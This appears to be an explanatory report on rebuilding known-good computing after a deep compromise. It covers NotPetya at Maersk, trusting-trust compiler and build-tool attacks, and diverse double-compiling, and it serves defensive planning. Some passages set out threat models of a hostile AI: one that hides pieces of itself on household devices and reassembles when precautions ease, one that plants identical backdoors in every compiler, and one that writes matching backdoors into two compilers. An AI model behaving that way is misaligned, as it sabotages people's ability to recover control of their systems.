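# Technical indicators that known-good computing cannot be rebuilt from surviving systems

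## What does it mean that trustworthy computing cannot be rebuilt?

Known-good computing means software and hardware that someone has checked against a reference fixed before a compromise, or has built from parts checked in that way. After an ordinary cyberattack, an organisation restores known-good computing from backups, suppliers or machines that the attack missed. A far worse attack, such as one by a hostile AI that had spread through both software and hardware, could leave people unsure whether any surviving machine can still produce a computer they can trust. They would then have to choose between working with the surviving machines and opening a recovery archive, an offline store of clean software, hardware, source code and reference hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents) sealed beforehand for rebuilding after a disaster. Researchers have published little on which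 signs would justify opening the archive, and most of the useful evidence comes from work on other problems, such as incident response and firmware protection.

### One disk from West Africa

In June 2017 the shipping company A.P. Møller-Maersk, which had nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, lost most of its Windows computers within minutes. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), traces the infection to a Ukrainian tax program on a Maersk computer in Odessa. Attackers believed to work for Russian military intelligence had planted malware, now known as NotPetya, in the program's updates. The malware scrambled data and demanded a ransom, but it was meant to destroy.

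Maersk found backups for most of its individual servers but at first could not find a copy of its directory, the record of which users and machines may reach which systems. It kept the directory on about 150 servers called domain controllers, which were set up to restore one another if any failed. Nobody had planned for losing all of them at once. After telephoning hundreds of IT staff around the world, the recovery team learned of one intact controller in Ghana, where a blackout had cut the office off from the network during the attack. The office's connection was too slow to send the data, so employees carried the disk to Britain by way of Nigeria. Maersk then rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, though full recovery took nearly two months.

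Two Maersk security chiefs put the surviving server in Lagos. Adam Banks, who ran the response, did so in a 2025 talk, as Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) reports. His successor, Andrew Powell, did too, according to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*. The stop in Nigeria may explain the confusion over the location. All three accounts agree that the server escaped because a power cut had taken it offline while the malware spread. This gave people a reason to trust the disk that did not depend on examining it, because no infected computer could have faked the power cut.

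Luck may have done no more than save Maersk time. Banks estimated that the disk saved up to four weeks, which implies that the company would have recovered without it.

### Destroyed and subverted systems

Destruction is easy to see. Banks's staff searched the Copenhagen office and found eight working computers out of 3,492. One clean copy is enough to replace systems destroyed in an attack, and the hard part is finding and moving it.

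Systems keep working after intruders subvert them. Maersk's directory ran on Microsoft's Active Directory, the most widely used product of its kind, and intruders often prefer occupying such a directory to wrecking it. Agencies from five countries warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and mitigating Active Directory compromises* that skilled intruders may stay inside one for months or even years. Some of their methods leave the same log entries as ordinary work. In one, an intruder requests an access ticket that any user is entitled to request, then works out a password from it. Evicting the most determined intruders can require rebuilding the directory.

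Suppose NotPetya's makers had secretly controlled Maersk's directory for a year and destroyed nothing. Restoring the disk from West Africa would then have restored the intruders' access along with the data. Comparing the disk with the other 150 controllers would not have helped, because matching copies are independent evidence only if they have separate histories, and the controllers copied their contents from one another.

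Ordinary incident response already faces this problem. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2025, advises responders to check backups for signs of compromise before restoring from them. It adds that they may have to replace the hardware of every compromised system if the intruder is highly sophisticated and the intruder's methods are not fully known. Both steps assume help from outside the compromised systems, namely a checking tool that the intruder has not touched and a supplier whose new machines are clean.

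### Layers that check one another

A computer works in layers. Applications run on the operating system, which runs on firmware, which runs on the chips. Firmware is software stored in a device's own chips that runs before or beneath the operating system. The draft *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017) notes that a single system may contain tens or even hundreds of small controllers with their own programmable firmware, in parts such as disks, network cards and graphics processors. When NIST released the final version the following year, it observed that owners may rarely or never update the firmware in a device.

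Two more layers, the toolchain and keys, do not fit neatly into the stack. The toolchain is the compiler, linker and other programs that turn source code into programs a machine can run. Keys are numbers a machine uses to verify that software comes from its supposed maker. They include certificate roots, which are public keys that a manufacturer installs in advance as the basis for trusting other keys and signed software.

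| Layer | Usual way to check it | What the check depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Run test programs, or examine samples with laboratory instruments | The test software, and the computers that drive the instruments |
| Firmware | Read it out and compare its hash with a reference | The operating system or external device that does the reading |
| Operating system | Have the firmware verify a signature at start-up | Firmware and keys |
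| Toolchain | Rebuild it from source and compare | A toolchain |
| Applications | Verify a signature, or repeat the build | Operating system, toolchain and keys |
| Keys | Compare them with a copy from elsewhere | The program that displays them, and whoever supplied the copy |

The tools used to check a computer depend on other systems that may also be compromised. An investigator who suspects a laptop's firmware can use the operating system to read it out, but the firmware started that operating system and may still control what the operating system reads. An external reader avoids this problem, but it has its own firmware, which was compiled with a toolchain on another computer. If the compromise may have reached every layer, a passed check shows only that the tool and the system it checked agree, and both remain suspect.

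Arbaugh, Farber and Smith (1996), in *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture*, gave this dependence a precise form. Their design, AEGIS, starts a personal computer one level at a time, and each level checks the next before handing over control:

I₀ = True
Iᵢ₊₁ = Iᵢ ∧ Vᵢ(Lᵢ₊₁)

Here Iᵢ records whether level i is intact, Lᵢ₊₁ is the next level up, and ∧ means "and". In the check Vᵢ, level i computes a hash of the next level and compares the result with a stored signature. The second line means that a level counts as intact only if the level below it is intact and the check succeeds. The first line is an explicit assumption by Arbaugh and colleagues that nobody has tampered with the motherboard, the processor or a small part of the start-up memory.

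Each level in the chain can only pass on trust from the level below it. If an adversary controls level 0, every later check can still return True, because level 0 runs the first check and chooses what runs next. Restoring trust requires something from outside the chain, such as a hash written down before the compromise or a machine the adversary never reached.

### What rebuilding needs

Arbaugh and colleagues also considered what a machine should do when a check fails. If it issues a warning and carries on, it may run malicious code, and if it refuses to start, an attacker can disable it at will. They preferred to have it fetch a clean replacement, which meant also assuming a trusted source of replacement parts and a certificate authority, a body that vouches for which key belongs to whom.

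AEGIS replaces finished components on one machine. People who had to rebuild computing in general would also need to make new components, so their list is somewhat longer:

- A usable machine, with chips and firmware that will run a build without interfering in it.
- A toolchain, or a bootstrap seed from which to make one. The seed is the set of ready-made programs that come first and that people must trust at the start.
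- Authentic source code, free of the adversary's edits.
- A way to authenticate both the source and the results, such as keys or reference hashes that predate the compromise. Without it a clean program may well exist, but nobody can pick it out.

Rebuilding fails if any one of these is missing. Each may have several recovery paths. A recovery path is one complete way of supplying what is needed, such as one independent compiler or one type of machine that people can restore. One working path for each is enough, as long as the paths work together. For example, a clean compiler is useless if it runs only on machines that nobody can trust.

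Maersk got nearly all of this from other companies. It did not need to compile an operating system, because Microsoft sells one ready-made. Banks's team prepared a clean installation and sent it over the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte to local offices, whose staff copied it to USB sticks. If the attack had also subverted these suppliers, Maersk would have had no one to provide what it needed to rebuild.

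### Flaw, compromise, irrecoverability

After an attack, people can easily confuse the claims that a flaw exists, that systems are compromised, and that no recovery path is left. The Maersk case illustrates the differences fairly well.

NIST defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone may exploit or that an event may accidentally trigger. The US National Security Agency found one in Windows file-sharing software and, as Steinberg and colleagues recount, kept it secret for five years. A computer with that weakness was exposed to attack but might not have been compromised.

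A system is compromised when somebody has got into it. This can happen even after the flaw has been fixed. NotPetya also stole passwords from memory and used them to enter machines that already had Microsoft's patch. NIST uses the term "indicators of compromise" for technical traces which suggest that an attack is coming, is under way or has already happened.

Irrecoverability means that every recovery path has failed for at least one of the four requirements. Maersk had the flaw and suffered the compromise, but it never came close to irrecoverability. NIST uses recoverability as a factor in ranking incidents, but its glossary has no entry for the condition in which recovery is impossible. An implant (malicious code placed so that it survives ordinary cleaning) in every laptop of one brand would be a grave compromise, but it would be weak evidence of irrecoverability as long as other brands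 could still be used to rebuild.

"Impossible" also needs a time limit. Steinberg and colleagues write that nobody could ever retrieve the data that NotPetya had scrambled. According to Banks, Microsoft could break the encryption, but only one device at a time, which was too slow for a company with tens of thousands of them. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly sorts incidents with runaway AI systems by whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible", but leaves detection and verification out of scope, so offers no test for telling which has happened. A usable claim about rebuilding would have to name the time and resources available, for example that nobody can obtain a trustworthy compiler within ninety days using the machines at hand.

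### Supporting a negative claim

Saying that trustworthy computing cannot be rebuilt means that no recovery path is left, including paths nobody has thought of. Failed attempts therefore cannot prove the claim, however many there are, though a single success would disprove it.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that observation can show a system to be insecure but can never show an arbitrary system to be secure. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, likewise treats the claim that a system is secure as a universal claim, which no amount of favourable evidence confirms. Herley adds that if nobody can demonstrate security, nobody can refute the claim that some measure is necessary for it, because that would require showing a system to be secure without the measure.

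"We must open the archive" is a statement of that kind. Someone who believes it can reply to every apparently clean rebuild that the testers may have missed something the adversary hid, so experiments cannot settle the argument as long as "trustworthy" means "secure".

The narrower notion of known-good makes the question testable, because people with a trustworthy computer can check whether a program matches a hash recorded before the attack. No such test can show that the program is free of flaws. A known-good copy of the Windows version that Maersk was running in 2017 would still contain the bug that NotPetya exploited. People can start from known-good software, but they may have to repair it before they put it on a network.

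The claim that trustworthy computing cannot be rebuilt can therefore be supported only for a specific list of recovery paths. People list the paths they know of, try each one by a stated method, and record the result. If every attempt fails, they may conclude only that these paths did not work when tried in these ways. Each recorded result is an indicator, meaning an observation, made by a stated method, that bears on whether surviving systems can still supply known-good computing. A failure may also have an ordinary cause, such as a missing file or a tired engineer's mistake, so it is stronger evidence when a second team repeats it independently. Missing paths weaken the conclusion, which is a good reason to draw up the list before an emergency.

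### What a recovery archive is for

The disk from West Africa served as a recovery archive by accident. In a 2019 conference talk reported by Dark Reading, Powell said that NotPetya's makers had designed it to destroy online backups, and that the lesson was to invest in offline ones. An archive kept deliberately gives people a reference from outside the group of systems being checked against each other.

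The archive keeps its value only while it stays sealed. Using it requires connecting its contents to something, and a surviving machine may alter what it copies. Write-protecting the archive preserves only the original. Archived computers avoid this problem at first, but once they join a network they face the same adversary as every other computer, and their software lacks every fix released since they were sealed. The adversary may also learn exactly which programs and hashes people plan to rely on. A second sealed copy reduces the loss of software, but spare hardware is more expensive to duplicate.

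An AI adversary could make this worse by waiting. Gruetzemacher describes a system that hides pieces of itself on household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news for signs that people are relaxing their precautions and then reassembles it. An archive opened at that moment would be exposed to the reassembled system. Gruetzemacher thinks replacing the network and the computers would give nearly complete confidence, though people would be unlikely to attempt it unless the damage had come close to threatening human existence. The factories that made the replacements would also need trustworthy computers.

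A trigger condition is a written rule that sets which indicators, at which thresholds, call for a decision to open the archive. It has to guard against two errors. A false opening exposes the archive when surviving systems would have been enough. A missed opening leaves the archive sealed when surviving systems are not enough, and people go on building with subverted tools. Missed openings are harder to notice, since subverted machines may go on working normally.

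## How does a compromised build tool hide, and what has exposed one?

People who find malicious code in a program usually delete it and rebuild the program from clean source. If the compiler inserted the code, the rebuild puts it back. In a trusting-trust attack, the compiler also inserts the malicious code into each new copy of itself, so rebuilding the compiler does not remove it either.

Paul Karger and Roger Schell gave the first public warning in 1974, in a US Air Force review of the Multics operating system. They pointed out that the compiler for the language PL/I was itself written in PL/I, so a backdoor in it could survive recompilation. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) quotes their judgement that such backdoors were more complex than others but "quite practical to implement".

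### A backdoor with no source code

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made the attack famous in a 1983 lecture, published the next year as "Reflections on Trusting Trust". It relies on the harmless fact that a compiler can pass on information missing from its source code. For example, programmers write `\n` for the character that starts a new line, and the compiler has to turn this into the number 10. The first compiler to do so must have the number 10 in its source. After that, programmers can replace the number with `\n`, because the existing compiler already translates it. Each new compiler then gets the number from the one that compiled it.

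Thompson passed on a backdoor in the same way. His altered compiler added a secret password when it compiled the Unix login program, and when it compiled the compiler itself, it added the code that made both changes. Thompson could then restore the compiler's original source. Anyone who read that source would find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the altered compiler would produce another altered compiler.

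Forty years after the lecture, Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, obtained the code from Thompson, which was 99 lines plus a 20-line script, and ran it on an emulator of 1970s Unix. Cox installed the altered compiler, rebuilt the compiler and the login program from clean source, and logged in as administrator with the secret password. Skrimstad (2018), in *Improving Trust in Software through Diverse Double-Compiling and Reproducible Builds*, showed that the attack still works on modern tools by demonstrating a version for the compiler of the Go programming language.

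The usual checks miss a compromised compiler. Many compiler projects have a compiler rebuild itself and then test whether successive copies match. Wheeler notes that a maliciously corrupted compiler can pass this test, and in Cox's run the altered compiler settled into copies that matched bit for bit. Testing the login program would not reveal the change, because the program works properly until someone types the secret password. Examining the compiled program instead of the source would not help either, because according to Wheeler, Thompson had also subverted the tool that displayed it.

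The altered compiler was larger than the clean one, at 12,918 bytes compared with 10,724, but only someone with a clean copy or a record of its size could have noticed the difference.

### The compiler that grew

Thompson tried the attack on colleagues at Bell Labs, and accounts of what happened seem to conflict. Wheeler writes that it "was never detected". Cox compared many accounts and concludes that the target, the PWB group, noticed its compiler growing each time it compiled itself and eventually ended up with a clean one.

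Thompson told Cox that the growth came from a bug that added a stray byte to a piece of text in the backdoor at every rebuild. Unix then rounded programs up to an even number of bytes, so the compiler file would have grown by two bytes at every second rebuild, not by one byte each time, as the story is usually told.

Thompson's remarks at a 2023 conference largely reconcile the accounts. He said that the group never found the backdoor but broke it "because of some technical effect" without learning what it was, so they had detected only a symptom. *Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes, adds that they recompiled the compiler from assembly, a language much closer to what the machine runs, and so accidentally broke the chain of infected compilers. If this second-hand detail is right, they recovered without a diagnosis because they could rebuild the compiler without using the infected one.

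The symptom was also avoidable. The surviving code, which Cox ran, does not have the bug, and compilers built with it stay the same size.

### A carrier that is not a compiler

In Thompson's method, the compiler must recognise its own source, so a large enough change to that source can stop the backdoor from spreading. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) removed this weakness by using strip, a tool that deletes unneeded information from finished programs and never reads source code.

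They worked with NixOS, a version of Linux whose developers build it from a bootstrap seed of roughly twenty ready-made programs. They altered the seed's copy of strip and left all the source code and build instructions alone. NixOS runs strip on almost every program at the end of its build, including each new copy of strip. According to Malka and colleagues, a tool can carry an attack of this kind if it meets three conditions:

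- People must trust a ready-made copy of the tool before they build it from source.
- An existing copy must modify the newly built copy.
- The modified copy must do the same job in later builds.

The team then built a complete graphical installer, and every package built successfully. Of the 3,791 programs in it that they could start from the command line, 3,790 displayed a message showing that they carried the added code. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions do not run strip. The affected programs were written in several languages, whereas an altered compiler reaches only the languages it compiles. The final build tools no longer referred to the seed, so a list of what they need to run would not have led an investigator back to it.

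No functional test failed. The tests had a simulated user install the system and work with graphical applications, so they checked that programs did what they should, but not that they did nothing else. The added code only printed its message, and did not print it during builds. The result shows that someone can alter thousands of programs without breaking them, and that tests of this kind would not detect the change.

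Malka and colleagues also examined about forty other tools that NixOS uses in its builds. `patchelf`, which modifies finished programs, meets all three conditions, and the ordinary copying tools `cp` and `install` plausibly do. Tools such as `make` and `tar` do not, because they do not normally rewrite finished programs. Anyone planning to rebuild from surviving systems therefore needs clean copies of more than the compiler. Diverse double-compiling, which tests a compiler against an independent one, would miss an altered `strip` if both sides of the comparison used it. Rebuilders who all start from the same seed would also get the same altered result.

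The study is limited to a prototype for one distribution on one type of processor, and other distributions may not run strip by default. The attacker must already be able to replace a program in the seed. The team also made the added code easy to spot, with a visible message and an obvious label inside each file. They warn that a real attacker could infect only new copies of strip until the attack reached its target, perhaps years later.

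### Induc and XcodeGhost

Attackers have compromised real build processes in simpler ways than Thompson's design. The closest to his was Induc, a virus that targeted Delphi, a tool for writing Windows programs. An infected program searched the computer for Delphi and altered one of its standard libraries. Every program that Delphi then compiled contained the virus and could infect copies of Delphi on other machines.

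The Russian programmer Aleksandr Alekseev identified the virus on 12 August 2009. His account, *Check your Delphi’s installation* (EurekaLog, 2009), starts with a forum question about an unexplained "runtime error 3". The virus had a bug that crashed infected programs on machines with damaged Delphi settings. Several people had already noticed a program modifying Delphi every time it ran, but had not investigated. Alekseev concludes that the virus "was detected only because it is buggy".

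Securelist's *A short history of Induc*, published by the antivirus company Kaspersky, estimates that Induc had gone unnoticed for about a year. The earliest infected files appeared to date from November or December 2008, but nobody could be sure because Delphi does not record when it compiles a program. Antivirus products missed Induc because it did nothing except copy itself. Alekseev sent a sample to Symantec, another antivirus company, which replied that the file contained no malicious code.

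Security companies had even entered infected programs in their databases of clean files, so an infected program would have matched its entry exactly. Schouwenberg (2009) argued in *How clean is clean?* that this was a reason not to rely on such lists alone. Some programs also checked their own contents at start-up, but the virus had been inserted during compilation, so their stored checksums included it. These programs stopped working properly when antivirus software removed the virus. Neither check could detect the infection because the database entries and checksums were created after the compromise.

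XcodeGhost used a simpler method. In March 2015 someone began posting altered copies of Xcode, Apple's tool for writing iPhone apps, on Chinese forums and file-sharing services. *Who's Breaking into Your Garden* (Xiao, 2016) attributes their spread partly to trouble with Apple's download network. Apps built with these copies passed Apple's review and sent information about users' phones to the attacker. The public learned of it in mid-September. Antiy's *Analysis and Review of Xcode Unofficial Supply Chain Pollution Incident (XcodeGhost)* (2015) lists 692 infected apps by 20 September, including the messaging app WeChat. Xiao later put the number above 4,000.

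Antiy credits the discovery of XcodeGhost to the security team at Tencent, the maker of WeChat. Xiao gives two accounts of how it began. In one, an infected app had so many users that the attacker's server failed. The app then started slowly because it was waiting for the server to reply, and its developers investigated the delay. In the other, developers noticed odd network traffic from a simulated iPhone. Xiao, a professional malware researcher, had missed XcodeGhost on 10 August while analysing another malicious program that carried it.

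Apple's standard signature test, a simple check, would have exposed XcodeGhost on the first day. Antiy found that the altered Xcode failed the test, but the developers had not run it. According to Xiao, they had also switched off the Mac feature that blocks suspect software.

### SUNSPOT and xz

SolarWinds, a Texas software company, makes Orion, a program that large organisations use to manage their networks. Intruders put a backdoor into Orion without changing the compiler or the stored source code. SolarWinds dated the first break-in to 4 September 2019 (Krebs on Security, 2021). By February 2020 the intruders, whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence, had a tool ready for the company's build server. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, named after the tool, describes how it checked every second whether a build of Orion had started, swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor,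 and restored the original when the build finished. The tool also compared hashes before the swap, because a mismatched file might have caused an error that developers would investigate.

SolarWinds distributed the backdoored Orion program as a routine update from March 2020. The security company FireEye exposed it that December, fifteen months after the break-in. According to NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*, a member of FireEye's security team noticed that a colleague seemed to have two phones registered on his account, called him, and learned that the second phone was not his. After weeks of tracing the intruder, FireEye converted the finished Orion program back into readable code and found the backdoor.

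Investigators had nearly discovered the attack months before FireEye exposed it in December 2020. The US Justice Department noticed strange traffic from a trial copy of Orion in late May and called in Microsoft and the security firm Mandiant, according to a *WIRED* passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*. Mandiant, which examined a compromised server that spring, was part of FireEye. *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever*, a *WIRED* extract on beSpacific, recounts that the investigators pointed SolarWinds to a particular file, but its engineers could find no vulnerability in their code. If they were reading the stored source, it contained no vulnerability. The department went on to buy Orion in August.

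After FireEye's warning, the investigators still had to work out how the backdoor had got in. TechTarget's *SolarWinds response team recounts early days of attack* calls it a lucky break that a developer found a switched-off virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) that still held the compiled malicious code.

The attacker who compromised xz, a compression package used in Linux, tampered with the source itself. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) describes a few weeks of odd symptoms on computers running a development version of Debian Linux. Remote logins used too much processor time, and a tool for finding memory errors reported faults. Freund first suspected Debian's copy of the package, then found that the xz project's own repository and release files contained a backdoor, and published the finding on 29 March 2024. One part of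 the backdoor existed only in the release files. Most of it was in the repository, disguised as test data, as Patrakov (2024) repeated in a reply on the same mailing list.

### Would a clean rebuild have worked?

The usual remedy, rebuilding from clean source, would have needed something extra in every case.

| Case | Where the malicious code was | What a successful rebuild needed |
|---|---|---|
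| Thompson's compiler | The compiler | Clean source, and a way to compile it without the infected compiler |
| The strip study | One program in the bootstrap seed | Clean source and a clean copy of strip |
| Induc | A Delphi library, and programs compiled with it | Clean source and a fresh copy of Delphi, after deleting the infected programs |
| XcodeGhost | Unofficial copies of Xcode | Clean source and Apple's own Xcode |
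| SUNSPOT | The build server | Clean source and a server without the implant |
| xz | The project's repository and release files | Source from before the tampering |

Any copy of Orion that SolarWinds rebuilt from its own stored source on the infected server would have contained the backdoor. With xz, the build tools were sound, but the release files contained the backdoor, so even a perfect compiler would have reproduced it. A build from the repository probably would not have produced a working backdoor, because one part was only in the release files, but the repository would still have contained the disguised files.

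In the four real attacks, people could get what they needed elsewhere, from an installation disc, Apple, another server or an older release. None of these compromises came close to being irrecoverable, even though Induc and XcodeGhost affected thousands of developers' products.

### How much "no compromise found" is worth

As far as the accounts show, nobody discovered any of these compromises through a planned check of a build tool. The PWB group, Alekseev, Freund and the developers in both of Xiao's stories each noticed a side effect of the malicious code. FireEye noticed the intruders using the access that the backdoor had given them. Discovery also depended on who happened to see the signs, because people had encountered symptoms of Induc and the SolarWinds backdoor earlier and had not pursued them.

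These cases cannot show how often such attacks succeed, because an attack without a revealing bug might never have become a case. They do suggest that people looking for oddities will often miss a compromise that is there. How far an unsuccessful search should reassure anyone depends on the chance, *d*, that it would have found a compromise if there was one. If the search never raises a false alarm, then

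odds of compromise after the search = odds before × (1 − *d*)

If a team thinks a toolchain has a 50% chance of being compromised, and its search would catch nine compromises in ten, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 9%. If the search would catch only one in ten, the probability falls only to about 47%. The team could estimate *d*, the share of compromises its search would catch, by having someone plant harmless alterations in its tools beforehand and counting how many the search finds, but the estimate would hold only for alterations of that kind.

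The value of *d* would probably be lower after a disaster. Freund could notice slow logins because the computers otherwise behaved normally. Slow logins would not stand out on damaged networks and improvised machines. A team rebuilding after a disaster might also have only weeks to find a compromise, while Induc and the SolarWinds intrusion each went unexposed for roughly a year.

Comparing a tool with an older reference depends much less on luck. Apple's signature test would have detected XcodeGhost, and a recorded file size would have exposed Thompson's compiler. For Induc, Alekseev recommended installing Delphi afresh on a clean machine and comparing the two sets of files. A team that reports finding no compromise should therefore state what it compared the tools with and the date of that reference.

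## Can a second compiler or a tiny starting program restore trust?

After a severe attack, the only build tools known to predate the compromise may be in the archive. Two methods can work without those tools. Diverse double-compiling tests a compiler by rebuilding it with a second, independent compiler. A bootstrappable build makes a new compiler from a starting program so small that people can read all of it.

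### Compiling twice

Henry Spencer suggested diverse double-compiling in a short online post in 1998. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), which Wheeler first presented in 2005, gives the simplest version. Let A be the suspect compiler, S the source code that A supposedly came from, and T a second compiler by a different maker. Write c(S, X) for the program that compiler X produces from source S. The test has four steps:

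1. Compile S with A and check that the result, c(S, A), is identical to A. If it is not, the testers do not yet control everything that affects the output, and they need to fix that first.
2. Compile S with T. The result is stage 1 = c(S, T).
3. Compile S again, this time with stage 1. The result is stage 2 = c(S, stage 1).
4. Compare stage 2 with A, bit for bit.

The test can pass even if A and T produce different files. Stage 1 normally looks different from A, because T translates source in its own way and may even write code for another type of processor. Stage 1 should still do the same job as A, since both follow S. When Stage 1 and A each compile S, they should therefore produce the same file, and that file should be A.

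Suppose that A writes compact code and T writes bulky code. With invented file sizes, the test would go like this:

| Program | If A is clean | If A is infected |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 KB | 103 KB, including a backdoor |
| c(S, A) | 100 KB, identical to A | 103 KB, identical to A |
| Stage 1 = c(S, T) | 140 KB | 140 KB, no backdoor |
| Stage 2 = c(S, stage 1) | 100 KB, identical to A | 100 KB, different from A |

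Like Thompson's compiler, the infected A passes its self-check. It fails the final comparison because nobody runs A while building stages 1 and 2, so the backdoor cannot copy itself into them.

This version assumes that A's makers built it with a compiler made from the same source. Compiler makers often use an older release or a different compiler instead, which Wheeler calls the parent. The 2009 dissertation extends the test to these cases. If P is the parent's source, then stage 1 = c(P, T) and stage 2 = c(S, stage 1).

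### What Wheeler proved

The dissertation contains three formal proofs, which an automated theorem prover found and a separate program checked. The main one shows that if stage 2 is identical to A, then A corresponds exactly to S. In other words, A does what its source specifies and nothing else. The proof assumes that:

- T translates P correctly on the machine where the testers run it.
- P describes a compiler that translates S correctly.
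- The testers carry out both compilations as described. The attacker does not control how they obtain the files or the program that compares them.

T may be slow, faulty or full of backdoors, as long as it compiles P correctly.

Another proof, which needs more assumptions, shows that stage 2 will always match A if nobody has tampered with anything. The stated parent must have compiled A from S, and it must have corresponded to its own source. The parent must also be deterministic, giving the same output every time for the same input, and it must not depend on features that vary between systems. The remaining proof shows that the parent corresponds to its source if an earlier compiler translated that source correctly.

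If stage 2 and A differ, at least one of these assumptions is false. The cause could be tampering, a bug or a forgotten setting.

### Three trials

Wheeler first tried the method on tcc, a small compiler for the language C, with the much larger GNU compiler GCC as T. The files did not match because tcc had two bugs, neither malicious. It wrote some instructions in a longer form than necessary, and it stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12-byte spaces without setting the last two bytes, which kept whatever data was already there. After Wheeler fixed both bugs, the files matched. The trial showed that the procedure works, but it could have missed a backdoor that came from GCC, because GCC had also built the first tcc in the chain.

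The next trial used two small Lisp compilers by Wolfgang Goerigk, one of them deliberately malicious. Both could reproduce themselves from the clean source. The result of diverse double-compiling matched the benign compiler but not the malicious one. The differences included code that looked for a login program, which a compiler has no reason to do.

The last trial tested GCC itself, with Intel's C compiler as T. Wheeler and a colleague had hoped to test the copy of GCC that came with Fedora Linux, but Fedora had not recorded enough about how it was built. Wheeler instead built a fresh copy of GCC, choosing version 3.0.4 because Intel's compiler could not easily compile several newer versions. As before, the first comparison failed. GCC's build instructions were supposed to rebuild everything at each stage, but they reused one library from the previous stage. The compiler also contained the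 name of the directory in which it was built, so both builds had to use the same directory name. With these problems fixed, the results matched bit for bit.

The method can therefore handle a large, widely used compiler. But both trials on C compilers began with a false alarm, and finding the cause in GCC took a long time even without an emergency.

### Reading a match and a mismatch

A match means that people can look for malicious code by reading the source, which is much easier than reading the compiled program. But if someone has hidden a backdoor in S, as the attacker did with xz, both sides will reproduce it and the files will still match. The testers also have to read P, the parent's source, because an attacker could put a backdoor there and leave it out of S without preventing a match. Each match applies only to the exact file tested, so testers should record its hash.

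A mismatch is harder to interpret. In a reader comment under *Bootstrappable builds* on a news site, dvdeug (2021) argued that if copies of GCC built through different compilers differ, there is "almost certainly malicious action". Wheeler's GCC trial is a counterexample, because a fault in the build instructions caused its mismatch. A compiler without malicious code may also fail the test because someone added harmless padding to its file or built it with a different but trustworthy compiler.

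A team that gets a mismatch should therefore find out exactly which bytes differ and why. The Lisp trial shows that the differences can sometimes reveal the attack. If nobody can explain the differences, A remains suspect, but the team has not shown that it is infected.

### Could both compilers carry the same backdoor?

In the mailing-list exchange *Blog post about a talk by Ken Thompson* (2023), Jeremiah Orians objected that the method helps only if people first prove that one compiler can be trusted or that two compilers do not share a compromise. Wheeler replied that people can take steps to make a shared compromise unlikely.

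The dissertation argues this more fully. A backdoor needs a trigger, the condition that sets it off, and a payload, the code that then does the damage. To produce a false match, T must contain a trigger that responds to this particular source and a payload with exactly the same effect as the one in A. If T has a different backdoor that affects the result, the files will differ and the testers will know something is wrong. An attacker who does not know which compiler the testers will choose has to subvert every likely candidate in advance. The testers can also use several compilers in turn, or write one and keep it secret.

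This argument is strong against a human attacker who has infected one compiler, but weaker against an AI that has reached most of the world's machines, because the AI might alter every compiler it found. It could use the same design for all of them. If every altered compiler added the same malicious lines to S before translating it, stage 2 would match the infected A. Against such an AI, people need a positive reason to think that it never reached T.

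Wheeler suggests several ways to make T more independent:

- Choose a compiler that shares no code with A, and that nobody has ever built with A.
- Use one that is much older than A, from protected original media.
- Run it on a different operating system and type of processor.
- Change the source in ways that do not alter its meaning, such as renaming its parts, so that a trigger may fail to recognise it.

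A compiler's age is especially useful because it can be a reason to trust the compiler without examining it. dvdeug calls it inconceivable that a backdoor in a 1995 version of GCC could have targeted a modern version for a type of processor that did not yet exist. This argument holds only for a copy that has been out of an adversary's reach since 1995, because an adversary can alter an old compiler on a networked server as easily as a new one.

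Two compilers or systems can also be only partly independent of each other. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a test of GNU Mes, a small C compiler made as a starting point for building larger ones. Its developers built it on three versions of Linux with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and got identical files every time. The three GCC versions are closer to one independent check than to three. Wheeler points out that the systems also had much in common, including the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and the standard C library, so the matching files add only limited confidence.

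### Compilers written by AI

The second compiler, T, only has to compile one program and can do so slowly, so Wheeler notes that defenders could write T from scratch. AI could make this quick. The attacker would at least not have seen a compiler written after the attack, but it is less clear whether that compiler would be independent.

In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers working separately wrote programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs more often than expected by chance. Wheeler argues that this hardly matters for diverse double-compiling, because nobody would accidentally write a self-copying backdoor, let alone the same one in two compilers. But his argument depends on the compilers' writers not working together. If one hostile AI model wrote both compilers, it could deliberately put matching backdoors in them. Two compilers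 from the same model should therefore count as one, even if they share no code.

Two compilers from different models might not be independent if the adversary had tampered with both models. Someone would also have to compile a new compiler with an existing one, which could infect it.

Wheeler's conditions, though not any of the trials, imply that people should accept an AI-written compiler as T only if the adversary could not reach the model or the machine it ran on, or if people have read the whole source and built it with tools they have separate reasons to trust. The second option is realistic only if the compiler is small, so the AI should write readable code and leave out every feature the test does not need.

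### Other tools on both sides

Replacing the compiler is not enough if another tool can alter the result. For example, the altered `strip` from the NixOS study would add the same code to both A and stage 2, so the addition "cancels out", as Malka and colleagues put it.

Wheeler's GCC trial did not cover the assembler, the linker, the C library or the operating system, so it could have missed a backdoor in any of them.

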